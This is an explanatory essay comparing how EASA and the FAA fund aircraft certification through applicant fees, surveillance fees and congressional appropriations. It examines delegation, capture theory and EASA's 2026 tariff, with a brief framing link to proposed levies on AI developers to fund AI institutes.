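# Who Pays for Aircraft Certification: Applicant Fees at EASA, Appropriations at the FAA, and the Case for an AI Developer Levy

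## What a certification authority does and who can pay for it

In aircraft certification, a government authority checks that an aircraft design meets safety and environmental rules before the aircraft may enter normal service. The authority approves a design by issuing a type certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates in the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued them since 2003 for the European Union and some other European countries.

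EASA and the FAA pay their engineers and inspectors from different sources. About two thirds of EASA's budget comes from fees and charges, paid mainly by the companies it certifies. The FAA charges domestic manufacturers almost nothing and is funded by Congress, mostly from aviation taxes. A regulator funded by its applicants might be lenient with them or rush its work, while one funded by a legislature might run short of money. The same concerns now arise over AI institutes, the government bodies that test and study advanced AI models, because some proposals would fund them through a levy on AI developers.

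### From application to type certificate

The manufacturer of a new airliner presents the project to the authority's staff and applies for a type certificate. According to the seven-phase outline in the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency then assigns a project manager, works out how many staff the project needs and makes an initial risk assessment. At the same stage, EASA checks that the applicant is eligible and assembles a team of experts.

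Next, the manufacturer and the authority settle the certification basis, which is the set of rules the design must meet. It starts from the requirements in force on the day of the application, according to EASA's *Aircraft certification*. If rules written for older aircraft don't fit a new technology, the manufacturer can propose another way to reach the same level of safety, and the authority's engineers have to judge whether it is equivalent. They may also write special conditions for the novel feature or grant an exemption.

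EASA allows five years to certify a large aircraft under the agreed rules, with extensions if necessary. A US application for an airliner also stays effective for five years, according to the rule as reprinted by CustomsMobile. A manufacturer that takes longer may have to meet newer requirements, in addition to losing sales.

The manufacturer writes certification plans that set out how it will show compliance with each regulation, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The authority's staff decide whether those methods are technically sound and agree a schedule. EASA also decides how much of the evidence its own experts will examine, which it calls its "level of involvement". Britain kept this EU rule after leaving the Union. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.B.100 Level of involvement*, staff weigh the novelty, complexity and criticality of the design, along with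 the applicant's experience and past performance.

Showing compliance is the longest phase, and the manufacturer does most of the physical work. It builds the prototypes, supplies the engineering data and safety assessments, and runs the ground and flight tests, including fatigue and bird-strike tests of the structure. FAA inspectors examine the prototypes and authorise and oversee the official flight tests. EASA's experts review documents in Cologne and witness tests, with the level of detail depending on the risk.

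If the staff are satisfied, the authority issues the type certificate. This does not change who is legally responsible. A 2017 guide by the FAA and industry puts full responsibility for compliance on applicants and approval holders.

To sell an aircraft abroad, a manufacturer needs more than a type certificate from its home authority. The FAA validates EASA's certificates for European aircraft, and EASA validates the FAA's for American ones. The second authority relies partly on the first one's work but also examines the design itself, so authorities funded in very different ways review many of the same designs.

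### Production and continuing airworthiness

A type certificate covers a design but does not establish that a factory can build it reliably. For that, an American manufacturer needs a production certificate. The manufacturer documents its quality system, inspection methods and control of suppliers, and FAA staff audit the plant before approving it. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which is the last step of production.

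The authority continues to review faults and order fixes for as long as an aircraft type flies, work known as continuing airworthiness. European rules, collected in EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, require design organisations to run a system for reporting safety occurrences, and the authority has to read the reports and act on them. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, gave an example at a U.S. Senate hearing in March 2019 (*Senate Hearing 116-353*). Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive reminding pilots and operators of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the movable tail surface that controls pitch. Boeing applied for approval of a software update.

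Much of the work of continuing airworthiness has no applicant to charge. Nobody applies for an emergency directive, for example, as a company did for the software update. An authority funded only by application fees would need another source of money for this work.

### Delegation

EASA and the FAA both use delegation, in which people or units outside the authority, often on the manufacturer's payroll, make some certification findings for it. The FAA's predecessor began appointing private individuals to certification tasks in the 1940s, and a programme for companies followed in the 1950s to "supplement the agency's limited resources", according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005).

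The FAA now delegates certification work to companies through the Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA. A company sets up a separate unit whose members act as the FAA's agents. In a type certification project, the unit may review design data and find that they comply, but the FAA must assess the unit's work and issues the certificate only if it agrees, according to *Organization Designation Authorization*, an overview by the law firm Adams and Reese. There were 74 active ODA holders in July 2025, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025).

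The FAA can also take work back. It stopped Boeing's unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, so its own inspectors had to issue them. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA returned the task to Boeing for all aircraft of both types (FAA, 2026).

Europe reaches a similar result by a different legal route. EASA's *From idea to the sky* explains that a company that designs airliners must first get approval as a design organisation, so EASA oversees the organisation as well as the product. Staff who are independent of the original work verify the evidence of compliance, and the company then declares compliance in its own name. An approved organisation may also approve minor changes and repairs without going to EASA, as well as certain major ones that resemble work EASA has approved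 for it before.

Both routes move much of the cost of checking onto the applicant, whatever the official fee. In 2019, 1,461 Boeing employees worked in its ODA, according to the Eno Center for Transportation (2019). Elwell told senators that the FAA would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the delegated work itself, TribLive reported. His estimate is a round number from an official defending delegation, so it deserves limited weight, but it is about the same as the $1.80 billion that Congress provided for the FAA's entire safety oversight and certification organisation in 2026, according to the FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*.

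Elwell also said at the hearing that he did not want to give the impression that ODA was a way to stretch the agency's resources, and he stressed the expertise of the people in the units. But FAA guidance on units that certify pilots and other airmen suggests that resources are a consideration. The factors the agency considers before granting an authorisation include its workload with the company and the benefit to itself.

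A manufacturer that pays the FAA almost nothing still pays a great deal for certification, because it pays for the tests and the salaries of many of the people who check them. The choice between fees and taxes is about how to fund the work that remains inside the authority.

### Who can pay for the authority's own work

The most obvious payer is the applicant. The authority can charge a fee for each application, either as a flat sum or at an hourly rate, so that the company that causes the work pays for it. But its income then rises and falls with the industry's orders, and the authority bills companies that are still waiting for its decision.

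A wider group of regulated firms can pay instead. One method is a surveillance fee, which an approved organisation pays regularly for being overseen, whether or not it has an application pending. EASA collects both application fees and surveillance fees under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025). Another method is a levy on every firm in a defined group, regardless of applications. Both methods give steadier income than application fees, and the payment does not depend on one decision. But the payers are still regulated firms that will eventually want approvals.

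Passengers and aircraft operators can pay through earmarked taxes, as they do on a large scale in the United States, where a trust fund holds aviation taxes. General taxpayers can also pay, and their money reaches the FAA through the general fund, which is government revenue with no earmark. The argument for using general revenue is that preventing crashes also protects people on the ground who never fly. The argument against it is that certification mostly serves an industry and its customers.

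The company that receives the invoice may not bear the final cost. A manufacturer can try to recover its fees through aircraft prices, and an airline can do the same through ticket prices, so passengers may pay part of the bill under any of these systems. But who bears the final cost matters less for the authority's independence than who hands over the money and what that payer can demand or withhold.

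### The source of the money and control over spending

The people who fund a certification authority can be entirely different from those who decide how much it may spend, but discussions of regulatory funding often confuse the two.

EASA gets most of its money from industry, but the European Commission sets by regulation the fees and charges that EASA may levy. A manufacturer therefore cannot negotiate its bill with the engineers who are examining its aircraft. For the current tariff, the Commission consulted EASA's management board in July 2025, received a favourable opinion in September and adopted the regulation in November.

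In the United States, aviation taxes go into the trust fund whether or not the FAA needs the money, and the agency can generally spend from the fund only as Congress permits through an appropriation, usually for one year. The FAA's budget document is therefore a request to the appropriations committees.

The FAA collects overflight fees from operators whose aircraft cross American-controlled airspace without taking off or landing in the country. The figure for 2026 is $167 million. The budget transfers all of it to Essential Air Service, a programme that subsidises flights to small communities, so the FAA cannot use the fees to hire anyone.

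Calling a regulator "industry-funded" leaves out who controls its budget and whether it keeps the fees it collects. If a legislature caps the budget, extra fee income may not pay for more inspectors. If the regulator keeps its fees, a fall in applications can lead to staff cuts. Firms can also put pressure on a regulator that receives no industry money, through legislators who control its appropriation and have factories in their districts.

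The FAA's total budget also overstates what certification costs, because the agency runs the country's air traffic control, which EASA does not do in Europe. Of the $13.71 billion that Congress provided for FAA operations in 2026, $9.05 billion went to air traffic services and $1.80 billion, about 13 percent, went to safety oversight and certification. The agency had billions more for equipment and airport grants. Even the $1.80 billion is too broad for a comparison with EASA, because it also covers work such as certifying pilots and airlines, much of which national authorities do in Europe.

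### Capture, delay pressure and underfunding

The worries about funding come down to three possible harms, and each needs a definition that evidence could confirm or refute.

*Regulatory capture* is a regulator's lasting tendency to serve the firms it regulates at the public's expense. Signs of it would include managers who repeatedly overrule their own engineers in a company's favour, or an authority that accepts evidence from a large payer that it would refuse from a small one. One bad decision does not establish capture, nor does frequent contact with manufacturers, which certification requires at every step. If foreign authorities, during validation, regularly rejected features that a home authority had passed on its own industry's aircraft, that would also suggest capture. Agreement between them would be weaker evidence against it, because the foreign authority relies partly on the home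 authority's work.

*Delay pressure* is pressure on the authority to finish by a date that suits the applicant, even if that means skipping checks it would otherwise make. It can exist without any lasting bias. Evidence of it in project files would include tests shortened or dropped as a delivery date approached, open questions closed without new data, and staff complaints about the schedule. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* noted interest in how far schedules and deadlines had influenced evaluations, tests and inspections of the 737 MAX.

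Public assurances are weaker evidence. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, told a House committee in December 2019 that the review of the grounded aircraft was "not guided by a calendar or schedule", as reported in FreightWaves' *FAA won't recertify 737 MAX until 2020, administrator says*. Boeing and the airlines had expected approval by the end of that year, and the fact that they did not get it is stronger evidence than his statement. The pressure may also fall on delegated staff, who are accountable to the FAA for their findings but depend on the company for their careers. An FAA review team supports investigations into allegations that an ODA holder has interfered with its unit.

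*Underfunding* means that the authority lacks the money or staff to carry out its legal duties to the standard the law requires. The visible signs are backlogs, unfilled posts and missed inspections. In its request for 2027, the FAA asked for $17.2 million and 70 new inspector posts for commercial spaceflight, in part to clear a licensing backlog. The FAA has an incentive to emphasize backlogs when it asks for money, but this backlog can be counted. Authorities funded by fees can also face shortages. EASA may delay starting on a new application during an exceptional and temporary surge of work, and it charges for that application only once work begins.

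The speed of an approval alone does not show whether the authority is working well. An approval may be slow because the authority has too few engineers or because it is examining the design carefully, and it may be fast because the authority rushed or because the design is simple. Delegation can also hide a shortage of engineers, because an understaffed authority can let the manufacturer make more of the compliance findings and so show no backlog.

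## What theory predicts about a regulator's source of money

### Capture and the proof it requires

Most arguments about regulatory capture go back to the economist George Stigler. His 1971 paper, *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought industries usually prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then controlled entry to the American airline business and had not let a single new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

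In his explanation, a policy that favours an industry costs each voter little, so few voters learn about it, while the firms gain a great deal. A politician who refuses the firms can expect them to back an opponent at the next election. The industry gives political parties votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, in return for helpful regulation.

In Stigler's account, the industry pays politicians, and the agency's own income plays no part. Changing who pays the agency would therefore do little by itself. For the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage, Stigler advised changing its political support and no longer rewarding commissioners for serving the carriers. His theory predicts about as much industry influence over aircraft certification at the FAA as at EASA, provided the manufacturers have similar political influence. He also conjectured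 that a concentrated industry can invest more in lobbying, and few industries are as concentrated as large airliner manufacturing, which Airbus and Boeing dominate.

Stigler claimed more than his evidence supported. He showed that in the early 1930s American states set tighter weight limits on trucks where the railways' average hauls were short and trucks competed with them most. His three variables explained about half of the variation in limits between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. In a second test, on when states began to license occupations, more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". Neither test involved an authority that examines products for safety. A ProMarket essay marking the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

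Another economist, Sam Peltzman, defends a less absolute version, described in the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Safety rules can do good and still favour large firms, because a large firm can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective more easily than a small innovator can. Likewise, an established aircraft manufacturer might welcome expensive certification that keeps start-ups out, so industry influence could make some rules stricter.

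Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article. Capture has since become a routine explanation for regulatory failure, often with little evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, trace part of the problem to Stigler, who wrote that researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. Almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who follows that rule will nearly always conclude that someone has captured the regulator.

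Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard. A lasting tendency to favour the industry is not enough for them, because it must also come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

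In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come to share the railways' view. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture, but it shows only what one interested observer expected, not that capture occurred.

Manufacturers that pay fees also lobby, and they know more about their own designs than any official does. Either could lead to capture, so a critic who blames the fees has to show that capture would not have happened without them.

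Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture. At a regulator of airliners, a missed case can lead to hundreds of deaths, so evidence short of full proof still deserves some weight. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were removed or completely replaced, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves them positive. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. If certification is weakly captured, the sensible response is to keep it and fix its funding or oversight.

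### How fees could create dependence

An authority funded by application fees loses income when manufacturers submit fewer applications. A large manufacturer can postpone a project, cancel it or, over many years, move design work to another country. It can also lobby for lower rates or demand service in return for its fees, such as review deadlines. Such demands are a common worry about the user fees that drug companies pay in the United States. Managers who have to balance a budget may start to think of the manufacturer as a customer.

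The usual reply is that an applicant, unlike a customer, cannot go elsewhere. Airbus needs a certificate from EASA and cannot hire a more agreeable authority instead. A witness quoted in the Canadian parliamentary proceedings on openparliament.ca made the same distinction. The witness said that a body's independence depends on whether it is beholden to a firm that hires it on an annual or contractual basis, and that industry funding itself is normal at Canada's bank supervisor and deposit insurer.

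The reply is stronger if somebody other than the regulator or the payer sets the fee. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) advises that regulators should not set their own cost-recovery fees, which cover the cost of services and no more, without arm's-length oversight. Regulators often have more freedom in practice. The OECD's *Financial resources* draws on a 2021 survey answered by 57 economic regulators in sectors such as energy, water and transport. Of those that charge fees, 43 percent set the level themselves and another 45 percent propose it to a legislature or government body. EASA has a stronger safeguard than many of them, because the European Commission adopts its tariff.

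But a third party can be lobbied too, and it may have interests of its own. The OECD warns of problems where ministers set the fees and the state owns part of a regulated company. France, Germany and Spain all hold shares in Airbus, which is one reason to have the Commission set EASA's fees.

A legal duty to pay fees does not guarantee payment. Albania's water regulator depends on fees from water utilities, some of which have failed to pay. Because court proceedings are slow, it first meets the utilities' managers to agree terms, and goes to court only if that fails. A regulator in that position has to negotiate with firms it is supposed to oversee. An aircraft manufacturer has much less room to withhold payment, since an unpaid bill could hold up its own certificate and a delayed airliner costs far more than the fee.

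An applicant's threat to withhold business therefore looks weak in any single application. It is more credible over a decade, when one or two firms supply much of the fee income and the authority has engineers to keep employed.

### How appropriations could create dependence

When a regulator is funded by appropriation, manufacturers can influence it through legislators whose districts contain their factories, which is close to the mechanism Stigler described. These legislators can question the agency's budget, attach conditions to it, or ask at a hearing why an approval is late.

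Setting a regulator's budget every year adds to the risk. The OECD calls the budget decision a "pinch-point", when outsiders have more opportunity to exert undue influence, and 90 percent of the regulators in its survey go through it annually. A yearly budget is more exposed to short-term political demands than a multi-year one, so the OECD suggests that multi-year funding can protect a regulator from politically motivated changes.

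Defenders of appropriations answer that the same yearly decision makes the agency accountable. Legislators represent passengers as well as manufacturers. They can move money to a neglected task and make officials explain their spending in public. A regulator that collects its own income and answers to nobody for it could overcharge, or spend the money on work that suits its managers.

Stigler would have doubted that voters watch closely enough for this to work. But he thought the political system does act on preferences that a majority feels strongly, while ignoring weaker ones. Few people think about certification in an ordinary year, but many do after a crash. His theory therefore predicts that Congress will favour manufacturers in quiet years and press the FAA to be stricter after a disaster. Researchers could test this by looking at budgets and hearings.

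Governments can also fund a regulator with money from the industry's customers and let the legislature set its budget. Belgium's energy regulator used to be funded by surcharges on electricity and gas. It set the rates itself, within overall amounts fixed by royal decree. Since 2022, the finance ministry has instead collected a special excise duty and paid the regulator up to the budget Parliament approves. Under this arrangement, energy companies have no fee to dispute with the regulator, but they can still lobby Parliament over the regulator's budget.

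### Flat fees, hourly fees and levies

The incentives that application fees give the authority depend on how it calculates them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the authority pays its engineers €150 an hour and charges a flat fee of €300,000 to certify a design. The fee covers 2,000 hours of work. If the engineers find something odd and need another 200 hours, the authority loses €30,000. In general, if a project takes *h* hours at a cost of *c* per hour, a flat fee *F* leaves the authority with *F − ch*, so each further hour of scrutiny leaves it with *c* less.

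Now suppose that the authority charges €200 an hour, including €50 for overheads such as offices and computers. The same 200 hours bring in €40,000. After €30,000 in pay, €10,000 is left for overheads that the authority would have had to meet anyway. In general, a project of *h* hours leaves *(r − c)h*, where *r* is the hourly rate and *c* is the engineer's hourly pay. This amount grows with every hour as long as *r* exceeds *c*, so a rate that only recovers the authority's total costs can still reward extra hours on each project.

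In practice the engineers are on salaries, so the effect of a fee depends on how busy they are. When the authority has a queue, an extra hour on one project under a flat fee delays the next application and the income from it. Under an hourly fee, the extra hour only moves billable time from one project to another. When work is scarce, an extra hour has almost no effect on income under a flat fee, but under an hourly fee it lets the authority bill for time that would otherwise be idle. Flat fees should therefore cause the most trouble in busy years, when they reward haste, and hourly fees in slack years, when they reward slow or unnecessary work.

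These incentives act mainly on managers, who have budgets to balance. Engineers earn the same salary whether or not they ask for another test, so the incentives might never affect their technical reviews unless managers set targets for hours or closed projects.

The type of fee also changes the applicant's incentives. A manufacturer that pays by the hour saves money by submitting complete, orderly evidence, whereas one that pays a flat fee can leave the authority to sort out incomplete or disorganized evidence at no extra charge. But an hourly fee also gives the manufacturer a reason to dispute the hours, and a small company may find an open-ended bill harder to finance than a large one would.

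Under both types of fee, the applicant should owe the money whether the authority approves or refuses. If the applicant paid only on approval, the authority would lose income by refusing, which would create a clear conflict of interest.

A surveillance fee or a levy avoids most of this because the payment does not depend on any single decision. The 200 extra hours still use €30,000 of staff time, as they would under an appropriation, but they do not change what any firm pays. Most fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey charge this way, through periodic fees based on firms' revenues or activity. Only 19 percent charge for specific activities such as processing a licence application, so application fees like those in aircraft certification are unusual among economic regulators.

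The base of the levy also matters. A review of regulatory funding by the Academy for Educational Development (2013) lists both a flat assessment on each company and a recurring licence fee based on sales. A flat charge burdens small firms most. A charge on sales is easier for them, but it gives the regulator a stake in the industry's growth. In an industry with only a few large firms, refusing to certify one major airliner could noticeably reduce the sales on which later levies are charged. The regulator's income would still depend on its decisions, though more slowly and weakly than with an application fee.

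### Who bears the risk when applications fall

When manufacturers stop launching new aircraft, an authority that depends on application fees loses income but still has to pay its specialists. Flat and hourly fees both leave this risk with the authority, unless it has reserves or a government covers the shortfall. In 2020, Peru's transport regulator, which is normally funded by fees, needed extra money from the national budget under a COVID-19 emergency decree.

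Surveillance fees fall less in a bad year, because firms keep their approvals. A levy designed to raise a fixed total moves the risk of a downturn to the payers, who have to find the same sum from a weaker business, while a levy set as a percentage of sales leaves that risk with the authority. With an appropriation, taxpayers pay for staff who are temporarily underused, and the authority instead faces the risk that politicians will want the money for something else.

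Regulators describe the risks in much the same way. Those with fee income told the OECD that their main threat was a downturn in the sector or the weak finances of its companies. Those on national budgets named uncertainty and the transfer of money to other bodies or emergencies. One regulator had used supplementary allocations to cover a permanent increase in its duties. The OECD warns that such temporary money can limit a regulator to temporary staff. That would suit certification poorly, because the work takes years to learn.

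Combining appropriations with cost recovery seems natural. In *Strengthening regulatory oversight and evolving institutional frameworks* (2026), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, advises states to fund their aviation authorities through both, so that a fall in air traffic does not interrupt oversight. It also advises them to reserve the revenue for oversight, because some governments absorb aviation income into their general budgets.

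This advice offers limited help on certification fees because ICAO's policies on charges were written for airports and air navigation services, not for manufacturers seeking approval of a design. The policies do allow a state to include directly related oversight costs in what users pay. The evidence is also still to come, because ICAO has only designed the global survey of how states fund oversight on which it plans to base a study. A conference in November 2026 reaffirmed that charges should relate to costs and that states should consult users, according to ATC News' *Stronger regulatory frameworks will strengthen civil aviation worldwide* (2026). The conference's recommendations now go to the ICAO Council for review.

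The OECD figures give some reason to doubt that mixed funding is always safer. Among regulators with both fees and budget money, 41 percent said they had lacked sufficient funds over the previous five years, a considerably higher share than among those with a single source. Mixed funding might cause shortages if each payer expects the other to cover the gap, but a government might also add a second source because the first was already too small. The survey also went out in January 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted many budgets. The OECD concludes that no source of funding is universally right or wrong.

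### Predictions to test

The arguments above predict different evidence in project files and budgets. EASA and the FAA differ in much besides their funding, including how they delegate, so simply comparing the two cannot show which argument is right. A better test compares similar projects within one authority, or the same authority before and after its income changed. If Stigler is right that influence runs through politics, dependence should look much the same in every row, whatever the source of the money.

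| Funding model | Dependence on industry | Delay pressure | Underfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat application fee | Firms that supply much of the fee income get easier findings than small or one-time applicants with similar designs. | Engineers spend fewer hours on comparable projects when the queue is long, and close more questions without new data. | Income drops soon after applications do. Unusually complex projects lose money even in good years. |
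| Hourly application fee | Large payers get easier findings, and managers drop questions after disputes over the bill. | Pressure to finish comes from applicants more than from the authority's budget. Hours per project rise when work is scarce. | Income drops soon after applications do, but complex projects pay for themselves. |
| Surveillance fee or levy | Firms lobby over the total and the formula. Findings do not vary with what a firm pays, except perhaps where one firm pays a very large share. | Hours on a project do not change with the number of applications waiting to pay. Applicants' own deadlines still matter. | Income is steady when applications fall, but shrinks if firms leave or, with a levy on sales, if sales fall. |
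| Annual appropriation | Firms with factories in the districts of influential legislators get easier treatment. The effect weakens after a crash. | Pressure increases around hearings and budget decisions, and eases after a crash. | Shortages follow political disputes and competing priorities. Backlogs grow when applications rise faster than the budget. |

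## How EASA charges the companies it certifies

EASA charges flat application fees, hourly fees and surveillance fees, so several of these predictions apply to it at once. Which matters most depends on how much each kind of fee brings in and who decides how EASA may spend the money.

### The 2026 budget

EASA expects to collect €171.3 million in fees and charges in 2026, or 66 percent of its €259.1 million budget, according to its *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026). The EU's subsidy is €45.2 million, or 17 percent. Switzerland, Norway and other associated countries add €3.1 million. A higher tariff took effect in January, and EASA budgeted 22 percent more fee income than for 2025.

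Another €37.6 million, listed under "budgetary corrections", is a reserve of unspent fees. EASA's *2024 Final Annual Accounts* show an accumulated surplus of €56,098,526 on its fee-funded work at the end of 2024, and the 2025 budget lists exactly that amount under "budgetary corrections". Each year EASA counts the whole reserve as revenue, then records the part it expects to keep as a provision under spending. The provision for 2026 is €36.0 million, so EASA plans to draw only about €1.6 million from the reserve.

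The budget counts the reserve as both revenue and spending, which makes the total look larger than it is. EASA expects €221.5 million of new money in 2026, and 77 percent of that comes from fees. The usual figure of two thirds therefore understates how much EASA relies on fees in a given year.

Compared with the 2025 budget, fee income will rise by €30.6 million, but planned spending, excluding the provision, will rise by only €12.7 million, most of it for staff. EASA had planned to take €18.9 million from its reserve in 2025 because its income did not cover its costs, and more than half of the new fee income will cover that shortfall.

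### Where the fees come from

EASA earned €131.2 million from fees and charges in 2024, about 64 percent of it from fees that recur every year. The largest item was €24.8 million for overseeing maintenance companies outside the EU, which don't design or build aircraft. Annual fees on existing type certificates brought in €23.6 million, and surveillance of design and production organisations €18.9 million.

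Applications to certify designs, changes and repairs accounted for about €35 million, or 27 percent. Applications for new type certificates brought in €9.0 million of that, compared with €20.9 million from major changes and repairs.

A fall in applications would therefore hurt EASA's finances less than the phrase "funded by applicants" suggests. If manufacturers had submitted no design applications in 2024, EASA would still have kept almost three quarters of its fee income.

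### Separating fees from subsidy

Fees pay for certification and oversight, while the subsidy pays for regulatory work such as drafting rules. EASA has to keep the fees in a separate account and record the costs of the two kinds of work separately. Many of its employees and offices work on both, so it uses a cost accounting system to divide their costs between fees and the subsidy. In 2024 it assigned about 73 percent of its staff spending to fees.

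At the end of each year, EASA returns any unspent subsidy to the European Commission (€472,000 for 2024) and adds unspent fees to the reserve. Interest on its bank deposits, almost €4 million in 2024, also goes to the fee side of its budget. Since 2016, fees have also had to cover the employer's pension contributions for fee-funded staff, which cost €13.2 million in 2024. The EU's general budget covers the contributions for other staff.

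The separation between fee and subsidy funding has gaps in both directions. EASA's Management Board, made up of representatives of the member states and the Commission, has agreed that the fee reserve may cover shortfalls in subsidy-funded work from 2025 to 2027. If EASA does this, certificate holders will have paid for some rule-making that benefits the public as a whole.

Taxpayers carry a risk that the fees do not cover. In 2007 the Commission told EASA not to insure against damage claims arising from its certification and regulatory work, because the EU budget would cover them. A manufacturer's bill therefore includes nothing for the compensation EASA might owe if it wrongly certified an aircraft.

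### How the Commission sets the rates

Implementing Regulation 2025/2347 has governed EASA's fees since 1 January 2026. The European Commission sets the rates to recover the full cost of EASA's certification work and other paid services without building up a large surplus.

Full cost recovery applies to EASA's fees as a whole, but probably not to each task. The holder of a certificate for an EU-designed aircraft weighing up to 1,200 kilograms pays €320 a year for continuing airworthiness. EASA's official hourly rate is €347, so the fee covers less than an hour of work. If EASA spends more time than that on such a design, other companies pay the difference, most likely the manufacturers of larger aircraft. The low fees for small firms are deliberate, but they make EASA more dependent on the companies that pay it the most.

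According to the regulation's preamble, the fees should not "jeopardise the competitiveness of the Union industry concerned" and should take account of what companies can afford. European manufacturers can use this to argue for lower rates, which would leave EASA with less money for its work. But no fee in the tariff depends on a favourable finding, and a manufacturer whose application EASA rejects must still pay for the time EASA spent on it.

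The Commission also shares the decision with the member states. A committee of their representatives approved the draft in 2025, according to *Avgifter og gebyrer pålagt av Det europeiske flysikkerhetsbyrå EASA* (2025), a page on Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU law. France, Germany and Spain therefore had a say in the tariff even though they own shares in Airbus, but each is only one of 27 member states.

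Companies have a right to be heard before the rates change and to know how the Commission sets them. Every year EASA must give a cost breakdown to the Commission, its own Management Board and its Stakeholder Advisory Body, whose members represent manufacturers, aircraft operators, maintenance firms, airports and aviation staff. This last body only advises. EASA must also review the rates after two years and may then propose changes to the Commission.

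Once the Commission has set the rates, a company has little chance of gaining leverage by withholding payment. EASA normally invoices in advance and allows 30 days to pay. Late payers can owe interest at eight percentage points above the European Central Bank's main lending rate. If a company still does not pay, EASA may reject its application, or suspend or revoke a certificate it already holds. EASA continues to charge the annual fee during a suspension. An applicant in financial trouble may have to provide a bank guarantee.

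Payment records suggest that these powers work, or that EASA rarely needs them. In 2024 EASA wrote off only €4,000 in unpaid invoices. At the end of the year, customers owed it €1.6 million in overdue payments, about 1 percent of annual fee income.

A company that disagrees with an EASA decision can appeal to an independent Board of Appeal, but it has to pay first. The charge is €10,000 multiplied by a factor that depends on turnover, so a company with more than €1 billion in turnover pays €100,000. EASA refunds the charge if the appeal succeeds. Appeals brought in only €25,000 in 2024, so companies seem to rarely appeal.

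### The price of certifying a large airliner

EASA charges a flat fee for most of its tasks, according to its *Fees & Charges — FAQ*. It charges by the hour for much of the newer technology, including electric engines, vertical-takeoff air taxis, and drones that need full certification. The Commission does not explain the difference, but it is hard to set a fair flat fee for a kind of project that EASA has seldom completed.

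Suppose that a European manufacturer applies for a type certificate for a long-haul airliner of more than 150 tonnes. The fee is €2,885,540 for each year that EASA spends on the assessment. EASA charges the first year in full and any later time by the day, at 1/365 of the annual fee. If the project takes the full five years that EASA allows for a large aircraft, the manufacturer pays

5 × €2,885,540 = €14,427,700.

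That figure excludes the inflation adjustment EASA will make to all its rates every January, starting in 2027. If inflation stays at 2 percent, five years would cost about €15.0 million. The adjustment can be much larger than 2 percent. Under the previous tariff, EASA raised its rates by 8.3 percent in January 2024, and by January 2025 they were 23 percent above their original level.

At the hourly rate of €347, one year's fee equals about 8,300 hours of work, or roughly five full-time engineers at 1,600 hours each. An airliner needs specialists in structures, engines, software and many other fields, so the fee could fall short of EASA's costs in a project's busiest years and exceed them in quiet ones. Under the regulation, if a task requires more staff than EASA would normally assign, or staff of a different kind, EASA adjusts the fee to cover all its costs. EASA should therefore lose less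 money on unusually complex projects than it would under a flat fee.

A flat annual fee is a hybrid of the flat and hourly fees discussed above. EASA earns nothing extra for additional hours of scrutiny within a year, but if that work prolongs the project, the manufacturer pays about €7,900 for each additional day. EASA therefore has less to gain from rushing than it would under a single flat fee for the whole project. The manufacturer already has its own delivery dates to meet, so the daily charge adds little pressure to finish sooner.

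The table below shows how the European Commission's rates vary by product. The hours are the application fee for one year divided by €347.

| Product | Application fee per year of assessment | Equivalent hours | Annual fee after approval, EU design | Annual fee after approval, non-EU design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane over 150 tonnes | €2,885,540 | 8,300 | €1,621,840 | €505,820 |
| Aeroplane of 55 to 150 tonnes | €2,377,030 | 6,900 | €1,369,570 | €385,380 |
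| Aeroplane of 22 to 55 tonnes | €932,200 | 2,700 | €412,690 | €154,640 |
| Aeroplane up to 1.2 tonnes | €7,440 | 21 | €320 | €100 |
| Large turbine engine | €569,060 | 1,600 | €168,610 | €45,120 |

Manufacturers often develop a new version of an existing airliner instead of a new type, and EASA charges them much less for it. For an aircraft of more than 150 tonnes, the fee for the most complex kind of change is €1,123,200 a year, plus €140,400 for adding a model to the certificate. Together that is 44 percent of the fee for a new type. The discount makes sense if EASA can rely on its earlier work, but it also leaves EASA less money for examining a heavily modified aircraft than for a new one.

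Foreign manufacturers pay lower annual fees, as the last column shows, probably because their home authorities do most of the continuing airworthiness work. Special fee rules can also apply to applications from countries that have an aviation safety agreement with the EU, such as the United States, because validation takes EASA less work.

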